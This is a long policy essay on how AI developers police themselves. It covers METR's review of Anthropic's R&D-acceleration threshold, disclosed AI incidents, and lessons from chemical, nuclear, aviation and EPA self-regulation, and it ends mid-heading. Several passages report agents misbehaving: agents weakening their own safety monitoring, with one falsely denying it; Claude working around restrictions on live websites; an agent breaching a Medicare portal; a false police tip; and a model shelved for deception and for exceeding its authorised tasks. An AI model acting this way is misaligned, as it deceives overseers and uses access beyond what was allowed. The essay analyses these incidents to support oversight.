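One promise in Anthropic's policy has a numerical threshold, which is AI speeding up AI research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by that point, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. This promise is the best test case so far because METR got to see the company's internal data.

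METR earlier criticized Anthropic's February risk report, partly over a survey of the company's staff. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and pointed out that people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up. It also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that research would accelerate a great deal before AI could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the company's case relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

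Anthropic then changed the threshold. The contents list of its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons, and changes to the rules on redacting and reviewing the reports. Anyone comparing the company's claims over time has to check each one against the version in force at the time. In August, Anthropic stated that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" and that its models had not reached the threshold.

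According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), four METR researchers worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and headcount, staff surveys, and records of the company's spending on running AI agents.

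METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and a right answer. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
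|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement in August | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private numbers | 1.97 |
| Test scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Test scores including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

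Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4 from the test scores by treating one very large training run as a single jump instead of part of a trend. METR based its judgement mostly on other evidence, which it could not publish.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then, and that the August report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic's statement was literally consistent with METR's figure of 1.97, but it would also have been true at 1.1, when the company would have had far less reason to hurry with its precautions.

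A threshold of exactly 2 is hard to apply to a quantity this uncertain. Three of the six rows in the table include values both above and below 2, so a developer could pick a respectable method that gave a result on either side. The result also depends on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part caused by AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If total progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, counting only AI's share gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. To make this promise auditable, the company would have to fix the data and the method in advance, and specify what it must do when the range of estimates includes values on both sides of the threshold.

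The company's position changed within days. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, an earlier version of the prospectus for its share sale warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, the company said in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. On November 10, it announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner points out, the two November statements can both be true, because one is about a model and the other is about where the research is heading.

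The timing doesn't establish that METR caused the change. Anthropic had already warned investors that the moment was close, and a company selling shares has strong legal reasons not to mislead them. The prospectus may therefore be better evidence of the influence of securities law than of outside review or internal norms.

### What METR's review added

METR's clearest contribution came from its access to unreleased models. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument untenable. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account might well have agreed with Anthropic's August statement.

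METR also replaced a statement that progress was below a certain level with an estimate and a range. Its staff appear to have followed the evidence, since Zvi reports that they had not expected a substantial acceleration. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that some of them still disagreed with one another at the end.

But outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, accepted this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He defended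 the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

That is a fair argument against publishing the evidence, but not against giving it to a public authority that can keep it confidential. Zvi would have Congress subpoena it. An official who had read all 100 pages could at least say whether the redactions were necessary and whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

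The terms had improved by November. A few weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review altogether, though the company removed nothing and the reviewers did not change any conclusion. For the November assessment, METR had the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

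Its independence still has limits. Anthropic invited METR and agreed on the scope of the interviews, which left out especially sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic declined to provide information. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models for much of the analysis. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic offered one of the report's authors a job during the project, and the author declined. METR has since changed its policy to require anyone who receives such an offer to withdraw from the project. It also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

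This means that the arrangement depends on Anthropic's goodwill, though it doesn't suggest that METR softened its findings, which were unwelcome enough to make headlines just before the share sale. The company has since promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but it could presumably withdraw that too. An outside reviewer of this kind would satisfy the third layer of the White House Accord, which also has no legal force.

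METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving. It did not set out to test whether the company was keeping the rest of its promise by putting the planned security and monitoring in place. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it added only that it was evaluating the implications. The promise will have restrained the company only if it now takes the precautions, and no outsider has publicly confirmed that it has.

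One company's figures also can't represent the whole industry. OpenAI published its own research in November, with richer data than METR was allowed to show, and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. The two companies may really differ, or their results might be closer if both used the same method. To find out, a regulator would need the same auditor to examine both companies.

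### When the rules held

Some internal rules have clearly constrained the developers that set them. In late September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

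OpenAI gave up sales by holding back the model during a close race with Anthropic. This is better evidence that it keeps its commitments than any published framework, because a developer that was keeping up appearances would have found it cheaper to release the model. OpenAI also says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases in general.

OpenAI's decision still doesn't prove that there is a strong norm. Business customers don't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. California's law may also have pushed OpenAI toward it. The case would be more convincing if an outsider had compared the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed with those that GPT-6.2 Astra passed before its release in mid-November.

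Both companies have also published reports of their agents' misconduct. By October 16, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which must have made some of its research harder.

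The people affected by incidents often heard about them late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

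In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it probably misled nobody. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

A company that publishes a careful account months after a breach can improve its reputation and help other developers, but the owner of the breached system needs to be told while there is still time to look for stolen data and fix the vulnerability. A regulator should give the company less credit for publishing if it did not privately notify the owner in time.

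### Faults the company has not seen

A company may be late to warn people about a breach because it knew and kept quiet, or because it did not know. In the first case, it was unwilling to follow its own standards or ordinary decency. The two causes have different remedies, but a three-month gap between a breach and a warning is consistent with either. An incident report should therefore give the dates when the event happened, when the company noticed it and when it told the people affected.

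Most of the favourable evidence concerns developers' willingness to act on problems they know about. OpenAI shelved a model after its own tests found failings, and the incidents that both companies published were ones that somebody had noticed. The less favourable evidence often concerns whether developers can detect problems in the first place. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractor platforms while staff believed they were running, so even conscientious staff would have done nothing about it.

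Suppose a company notices 40% of its serious faults and fixes 90% of those, or 36% of the total. If its norms improved so that it fixed every fault it noticed, the share fixed would rise only to 40%. If it instead noticed 80% of its serious faults and still fixed 90% of them, the share would rise to 72%.

Good norms can improve detection indirectly, because a company that cares about safety will spend more on monitoring and its engineers will be readier to mention something odd. But engineers can't report what no one has looked at, and the monitoring can itself fail. On October 20, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence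 but had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI caught both cases, but nobody outside the company can tell how many similar ones it missed.

The number of incidents a company publishes doesn't show whether it has kept its commitments. A company that discloses 19 incidents may have had 20 and found nearly all of them, or it may have had 200. A company that watches closely could even look worse than a rival that never checks, because it would have more incidents to disclose.

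An auditor could search for incidents itself to separate a company's ability to notice them from its willingness to tell the people affected. Suppose a company logged 20 incidents in a year, and an auditor independently finds 10, of which 6 are in the company's log. The company seems to notice about 60% of its incidents, so the true number is probably nearer 33 than 20. If it warned the people affected in only 3 of those 6 cases, it tells them about 50% of the time when it knows of an incident. The company would need better monitoring to raise the first percentage and a firmer duty to notify to raise the second.

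Both figures would be rough because there are so few incidents. The first would also make the company look better than it should if the auditor searched only the company's own records, because both searches would miss the same things. To find faults that the logs didn't record, like those on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the auditor also has to test the systems directly.

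## What other industries show about self-policing

About a dozen frontier developers have been making safety promises for roughly three years, which is too small a record to show how well self-policing works in general. Other industries have policed themselves for much longer. American chemical companies began promising in 1989 to run cleaner plants. Those plants must report their toxic emissions to the government every year, so researchers can compare the companies that made the promise with those that didn't.

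### Promises without penalties

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It hurt every chemical company's reputation, because most people didn't distinguish one from another. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

Like a frontier AI framework, the programme's codes require a company to have a process but let it choose the target. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a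 "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so over the codes.

King and Lenox collected data on emissions from 1987 to 1996 at 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure, and checked whether members' scores improved faster than other firms'.

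Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation of yearly changes was about 0.4. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, though they were more confident that it hadn't helped.

Their comparison of periods before and after 1990 points the same way. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about 2 for members. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so anyone looking only at industry-wide figures might have thought Responsible Care was a great success.

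A comparison like this can mislead if the companies that joined were different to begin with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. One of their methods relies on the fact that whole companies join, but pollution differs from plant to plant. Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has less extra work to do if it joins, but the pressure doesn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If Louisiana plants whose owners joined for such reasons become cleaner than similar plants, the programme probably caused the improvement.

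Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of ordinary progress. The exact figure is less reliable than the direction. In an earlier draft, with a somewhat smaller sample and a measure of pollution per employee, they found no average difference in most versions of the analysis, an increase of 7–9% in a few, and an average improvement in none.

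Companies that polluted more than others in their type of business were more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as insurance, because a company could point to it after an accident as proof that it had followed accepted practice. Membership also made careful and careless companies look alike. If 60% of careless companies and 50% of careful ones sign a pledge, a regulator that initially thought a company equally likely to be careful or careless should put the chance that a signatory is careful at about 45%.

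These results apply most directly to pledges that nobody can enforce, such as the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord, and less to published frameworks in California, which are now legally binding. The results also concern routine pollution from plants. The industry created Responsible Care because of a catastrophe, but neither study tested whether the program made catastrophes less likely, and King and Lenox left out accidents because they were too rare to reveal much about a firm. Similarly, an AI regulator can count missed tests and late reports, but a drop in those doesn't prove that the worst outcome has become less likely.

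The association eventually required all participants to get independent certification, a change that *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates to 2005, after both studies' data end. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King summarises research on such schemes and concludes that effective ones use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. King also concludes that the more successful schemes often have third parties check compliance.

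### Which companies follow through

Some American companies have made a more specific promise, to look for their own violations and report them. Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. A regulator can see which companies have made this promise, but not whether they keep looking for violations after their fines are reduced.

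Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether industrial facilities follow through on commitments to regulate themselves, using data on facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on companies' own norms but can't replace traditional enforcement.

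Regulators don't choose at random whom to watch, so closely watched facilities may have differed in other ways. But if the link is causal, it complicates the case for auditing companies less when they have good norms. The earlier formula for the audit rate assumes that norms exist whether or not anyone is watching, while Short and Toffel's results suggest that a company's own controls may weaken when the regulator watches less closely.

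In the running example, a developer gains $20 million from a violation and expects to lose $50 million times the audit rate. Suppose the internal cost of the violation also rises with the audit rate, at $25 million times p, because the safety team has more influence when an auditor may be coming. At an audit rate of 0.4, the internal cost is $10 million. A regulator that assumed this cost was fixed would calculate that it could cut the rate to 0.2. But the internal cost would then fall to $5 million and the expected sanction to $10 million, so the developer would violate. The rate that deters is:

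p* = 20 / (50 + 25) = 0.27

The norm still saves some audits, though only about two-thirds as many as the regulator expected.

The finding about threats is a reason to doubt promises companies make to escape pressure. Six companies signed the White House Accord about three and a half months after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. If the others signed partly to avoid similar treatment, they resemble the facilities that were less likely to follow through. The comparison is loose, since nobody outside the companies knows why each one signed.

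Pressure does seem to lead companies to disclose violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to do so if they had recently faced enforcement or received immunity for what they disclosed. Other research on the Audit Policy, however, found no link between disclosure and inspections or enforcement. A company that discloses one violation because an inspector has just visited can still do little to look for others.

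### What a confession is worth

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) provides the best evidence that regulators should sometimes inspect a company less if it reports its own violations. The paper found that regulators treated self-reports as a sign of effective self-policing and moved enforcement resources away from the companies that made them. Those companies then improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that the regulators were right to do so.

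A regulator can learn from a company's decision to report its own violation because reporting is risky. In their 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short argue that a signal separates good companies from bad ones only if bad ones would lose too much by sending it. Joining a typical voluntary programme costs almost nothing, and the EPA promoted one by telling companies that they could choose how much time and money to invest. Admitting a violation is riskier because it gives the regulator evidence against the company.

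The working paper was less encouraging than the published article. On average, facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But the improvement was clear only at facilities with clean compliance records, and Toffel and Short found no evidence of it at the others. Regulators seem to have noticed the difference, because they gave an "inspection holiday" only to facilities with clean records. Short and Toffel's 2010 results also suggest that a company's history matters, but they aren't independent confirmation because the same two researchers studied the same programme.

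The EPA could check a facility's past inspections before deciding how much weight to give a violation the facility reported itself. Illinois's first audit reports on AI developers won't exist until 2028, and each developer will have only one or two for some time after that. A regulator that reduced audits after a developer's first self-reported violation would be easing inspections as the EPA did, but without the inspection history that made this safe.

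*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that most violations companies disclosed under the Audit Policy were minor, and that they more often involved reporting than emissions. This is partly because the policy excludes repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm. It also reduces only the "gravity" part of the fine, which reflects how serious the violation was, and not the part that takes back what the company gained.

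Suppose a violation saved a company $2 million, and the EPA would normally take that back and add a gravity fine of $3 million. If the company confesses on the best terms, it pays only the $2 million. If it stays quiet and is discovered, it pays $5 million, so confessing is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is above 40%. Filing a form late saves a company almost nothing, so confessing to that is worthwhile at nearly any chance of discovery. The number of violations a company discloses is therefore weak evidence of whether it would report a serious one.

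An AI regulator should therefore give more credit for disclosures that hurt the company making them. When OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and Anthropic reported the missing bioweapon filters, customers learned that important safeguards had failed. A regulator could reasonably learn more from either report than from 20 reports of documents published a day late. It should still ask how the company found the problem, because a company that discloses only what a journalist is about to print isn't policing itself.

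Waiving the whole fine would encourage companies to confess more serious violations, but it would also let them keep what they gained by breaking the rules. Auditing some of the companies that report nothing would encourage confessions without letting companies keep those gains.

### What inspections achieve

The studies of self-policing can't isolate the effect of inspection, because regulators usually visit places where something has gone wrong. Injuries often fall after a bad year whether or not an inspector comes, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the inspector's effect.

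California avoided this problem from 1996 to 2006, when its workplace safety regulator chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the regulator hadn't inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

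The comparison isn't quite a randomised experiment. The researchers didn't have the list the regulator drew names from, so they matched inspected firms with others in the same industries and regions. Some of these may have been firms that inspectors were supposed to visit but didn't. This is why the Department of Labor's review of the study rates its causal evidence as moderate, though it notes that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

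In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over that time. Only about $33,000 of this is the measured fall in compensation costs. Levine calculated the rest by assuming that each dollar of compensation brings another $2 to $5 in lost production and similar costs, a range taken from an insurer's survey of executives.

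The team found no sign that inspections harmed the firms. About 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the interval ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the study couldn't rule out moderate harm. An AI developer that had to delay a release for an audit might also lose far more than a small factory that spends a day with a safety inspector.

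Levine and colleagues' choice of data is a useful lesson for AI. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order the firm to keep better ones. Logged injuries can then rise even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s, very large factories' reported injury rates more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for bad records. Reported incidents will probably rise in a similar way after the first proper audits of AI developers, and a regulator that judges audits by those reports could conclude that auditing makes AI more dangerous. Records kept by others would be more reliable, such as complaints from the owners of websites that a developer's agents have broken into.

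The California study measured what happened to firms after an inspection, not how the fear of inspection affected firms that were never visited, so it doesn't test the deterrence in the inspection game. It does show that a visit can help apart from deterrence, perhaps because an inspector points out hazards that managers had missed. That would help with accidental faults like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms. But inspections don't always have this effect, and extra random inspections in India barely improved compliance.

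No one will be able to run a study like this on frontier AI. Suppose each of 12 developers has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and audits would cut that to 0.5%. The chance of getting through a decade with no catastrophe would be 30% without audits and 55% with them. Such a decade would be weak evidence that the audits had worked, even if they had halved the risk. Regulators will have to judge audits by more common failures, such as disabled safeguards and agents that exceed their instructions, though these may not have the same causes as a catastrophe.

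### How nuclear operators check one another

American nuclear operators have long seen a serious accident at any plant as a threat to them all. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work, and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but chief executives see how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

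INPO works alongside a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC stations inspectors at every operating plant, where they can enter the control room, read the records and attend meetings. It can also order a reactor to shut down. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and the NRC then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown.

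King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Rees thought INPO had advantages that Responsible Care lacked: it had fewer members, regulation limited economic competition among them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish anyone who ignored INPO.

Rees's judgement rests on a detailed case study. Every operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with similar non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this is common in concentrated industries, where nearly all firms adopt a programme at the same time. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to INPO. If all the leading AI developers adopted the same scheme at the same time, it would be just as hard to tell whether it worked.

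Even peer reviewers and resident inspectors together can miss a serious fault. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO's teams or the NRC's inspectors finding it.

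### How Boeing checked itself

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner, but it has never had enough engineers to check each part, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing chose and paid the employees who did this work for the 737 MAX, and they answered to Boeing managers.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. During development, Boeing gave the software more power and let it act at lower speeds, but didn't tell the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

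Boeing had a strong reason to play down the software. It was racing to match a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation found that in 2013 Boeing staff had discussed not describing MCAS to outsiders as a new function, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. The committee also reported that in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

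In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA, and the crashes cost it many billions more. This sanction, S in the inspection game, was far larger than any in the state AI laws. It didn't deter Boeing, presumably because those involved expected neither a crash nor the discovery of what they had withheld. A large sanction that follows only a catastrophe does little to deter people who don't expect the catastrophe to happen.

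The table compares the two arrangements.

| | Nuclear plants | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the delegated checking | INPO staff and employees of other operators | Boeing employees acting for the FAA |
| Who could punish the checkers for bad news | Mostly people outside the plant | Boeing managers |
| What the regulator saw for itself | Daily work at the plant, through resident inspectors | The items it kept for itself, and what Boeing told it |
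| Competition | Weak | A race with Airbus |
| How fast the technology changed | Slowly | Software changed late in development |

Boeing controlled both the people doing the checking and much of what the FAA learned about the software. That control probably contributed more to the Boeing failure than delegation itself, since the FAA had used manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. If the FAA's own engineers had followed MCAS through development, the agency would have had a better chance of noticing that the software had changed. Congress addressed the problem of control in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and making it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

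Frontier AI developers resemble Boeing more than they resemble nuclear plant operators. They race one another, and they change models and safeguards late. Their safety teams report to executives who also decide release dates. Peer review would be harder to arrange than at nuclear plants. An Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI would see commercial secrets, and might have reason to be harsh, or lenient in the hope of the same treatment later. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far an industry can punish its members.

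The government could copy the NRC's resident inspectors more easily, since two at each of a dozen developers would be only 24 people. But good candidates could usually earn much more at the companies they would inspect. Like the embedded auditors that Newsom asked experts to consider, resident inspectors would learn of problems early but could grow too close to the staff. For that reason, the NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one site, and an AI regulator would need a similar limit.

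## Writing a rule that trades inspections for internal controls

A regulator can reward a developer's good internal controls with fewer audits, without knowing whether its managers are conscientious. The developer only has to value having fewer audits and expect to lose that benefit if an audit goes badly. The economist Winston Harrington worked out the basic version of this idea in 1988 to explain why American firms mostly obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small.

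### Harrington's two groups

Harrington's regulator sorts firms into a light group, with rare inspections and small fines, and a heavy group, with more frequent inspections and larger fines. If an inspection finds a violation at a firm in the light group, the firm moves to the heavy group. It can return only after passing an inspection.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this on 114 students in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. Students in the light group faced a 20% chance of inspection each round and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, compared with 50% and 300 in the heavy group. In one version, complying cost 200 a round, and a student who passed an inspection in the heavy group had a 90% chance of returning to the light group.

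The average fine for violating in the heavy group was 150 a round, less than the cost of complying. But a student who kept violating there could never leave. After each round there was a 90% chance of another, so violating throughout would cost 1,500 on average. Complying in the heavy group and violating in the light one would cost about 880. So although the fine alone didn't make complying worthwhile, the chance to leave the heavy group did.

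The scheme's weakness is in the light group, where the average fine was only 10 a round and the best strategy was to cheat every time. Students complied 63% of the time in the heavy group and 11% in the light group, so the firms with the better status broke the rules more often.

Some regulators seem to behave roughly as Harrington described. Cason and Gangadharan cite research on American pulp and paper firms, which faced more frequent inspections for one or two quarters after a violation was discovered. Moffett, Bohara and Gawande (2004) apply the model to the US Coast Guard, which inspects ships extensively but penalises few violations. *Regulatory dealing*, in which an agency tolerates some violations to win more compliance elsewhere, could also explain this pattern. An AI regulator that meets the same dozen companies over security, testing and incident reports would be tempted to make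 such bargains. Publishing the terms of any credit would make these bargains harder to hide.

Harrington's two groups save no inspections if a regulator wants every developer to comply, as Friesen (2001) shows in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. In the model, the only advantage of the light group is a lower expected penalty for violating, so a firm that always complies doesn't mind moving to the heavy one. For partial compliance, Friesen's scheme with the fewest inspections never inspects the light group, moves firms out of it at random, and accepts that every firm in it is violating. A regulator might tolerate that for minor paperwork, but not for safeguards against biological weapons.

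### Making credit worth keeping

Credit must therefore include something that a compliant developer values. Suppose the regulator requires two weeks' notice before each release, but lets credited developers release at once. In the running example, releasing two weeks earlier is worth $20 million to the developer. If it releases a model every quarter and loses its credit for nine months after a failed audit, three releases are delayed. The value of the credit, K, is then $60 million.

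A developer that fails an audit now loses both the $100 million sanction (S) and K, so the deterring audit rate becomes:

p = b / (d(S + K)) = 20 / (0.5 × (100 + 60)) = 0.25

That compares with 0.4 for a developer without credit. If an audit costs the regulator $2 million, the saving is a modest $300,000 per developer per year.

Fewer audits alone couldn't supply a K of this size. If an audit costs the developer $3 million in staff time and delay, cutting the rate from 0.4 to 0.25 saves it only $450,000 a year. The rest has to come from faster releases, government contracts, cheaper insurance or a better position in court, which California already offers to some audited firms. Releasing a model weeks sooner also has an advantage over a fixed fine as an incentive, because the time saved is worth more during a race, when developers have the most to gain from cutting corners.

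The required audit rate never reaches zero, because a developer loses its credit only if somebody finds a violation. Even with K at $1 billion, the regulator would need a rate of nearly 0.04.

The regulator must also keep auditing uncredited developers at a rate of 0.4 or more, because they have no credit to lose and a lower rate would not deter them. A lower rate would also weaken credited developers' incentive to comply. At a rate of 0.2, for example, a developer that had just lost its credit could expect to gain $10 million by violating. Losing credit would then cost a developer $50 million instead of $60 million, and the audit rate needed to deter credited developers would rise to 0.27.

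Good controls can also directly reduce the number of audits needed, by making each audit more likely to detect a violation. Reliable records that raised the detection probability from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the deterring rate as much as a K of $60 million does, and the two together would lower it to 0.16. A regulator should therefore give the most credit for controls that help an auditor find violations, since it can value them without guessing what a developer would pay to keep its status.

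### The price of confessing

Audits miss many violations, so the regulator also needs developers to report their own. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that the penalty for confessing should equal the average penalty for staying silent, or be slightly lower. For an uncredited developer in the example, the average penalty for silence is 0.4 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $20 million. A penalty just under $20 million for confessing would make it the cheaper choice without making violations noticeably more profitable.

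If the penalty were $5 million, a developer could take its $20 million gain, confess and keep $15 million. If it were $50 million, the developer would keep quiet.

The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to investigate people who confess. But it has to keep auditing everyone else at the full rate, or nobody would have a reason to confess. In the version of Kaplow and Shavell's model with several kinds of violation, people who report that they did nothing wrong are the most likely to be audited. A developer that files a clean report every year shouldn't expect fewer audits as a result.

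A developer with credit that stays silent about a violation is audited less often but has more to lose, so its expected cost is 0.25 × 0.5 × $160 million, which is again $20 million. If confessing also ended its credit, confessing would cost it another $60 million, so it would stay silent. The rule should therefore let a developer keep its credit when it promptly reports a violation and pays the reduced penalty. Repeated confessions to the same violation should count as a failed audit, because the developer is probably treating the penalty as the price of continuing.

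Even a well-chosen discount won't get every violation reported. Kaplow and Shavell note that some people don't know they have broken a rule, and others know they are unlikely to be caught. If a violation left so few traces that an audit had only a 5% chance of finding it, silence would cost an uncredited developer $2 million on average, so it wouldn't pay $20 million to confess. The discount should also shrink as evidence builds up, because a developer that confesses the day after an auditor asks for the relevant logs has saved the regulator very little work.

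Accidental faults need a different penalty. A company gains nothing from leaving its bioweapon filters off by mistake, so the regulator can waive nearly the whole penalty if the company reports the fault quickly. The regulator would still have to check that the fault was an accident.

### Escalating in steps

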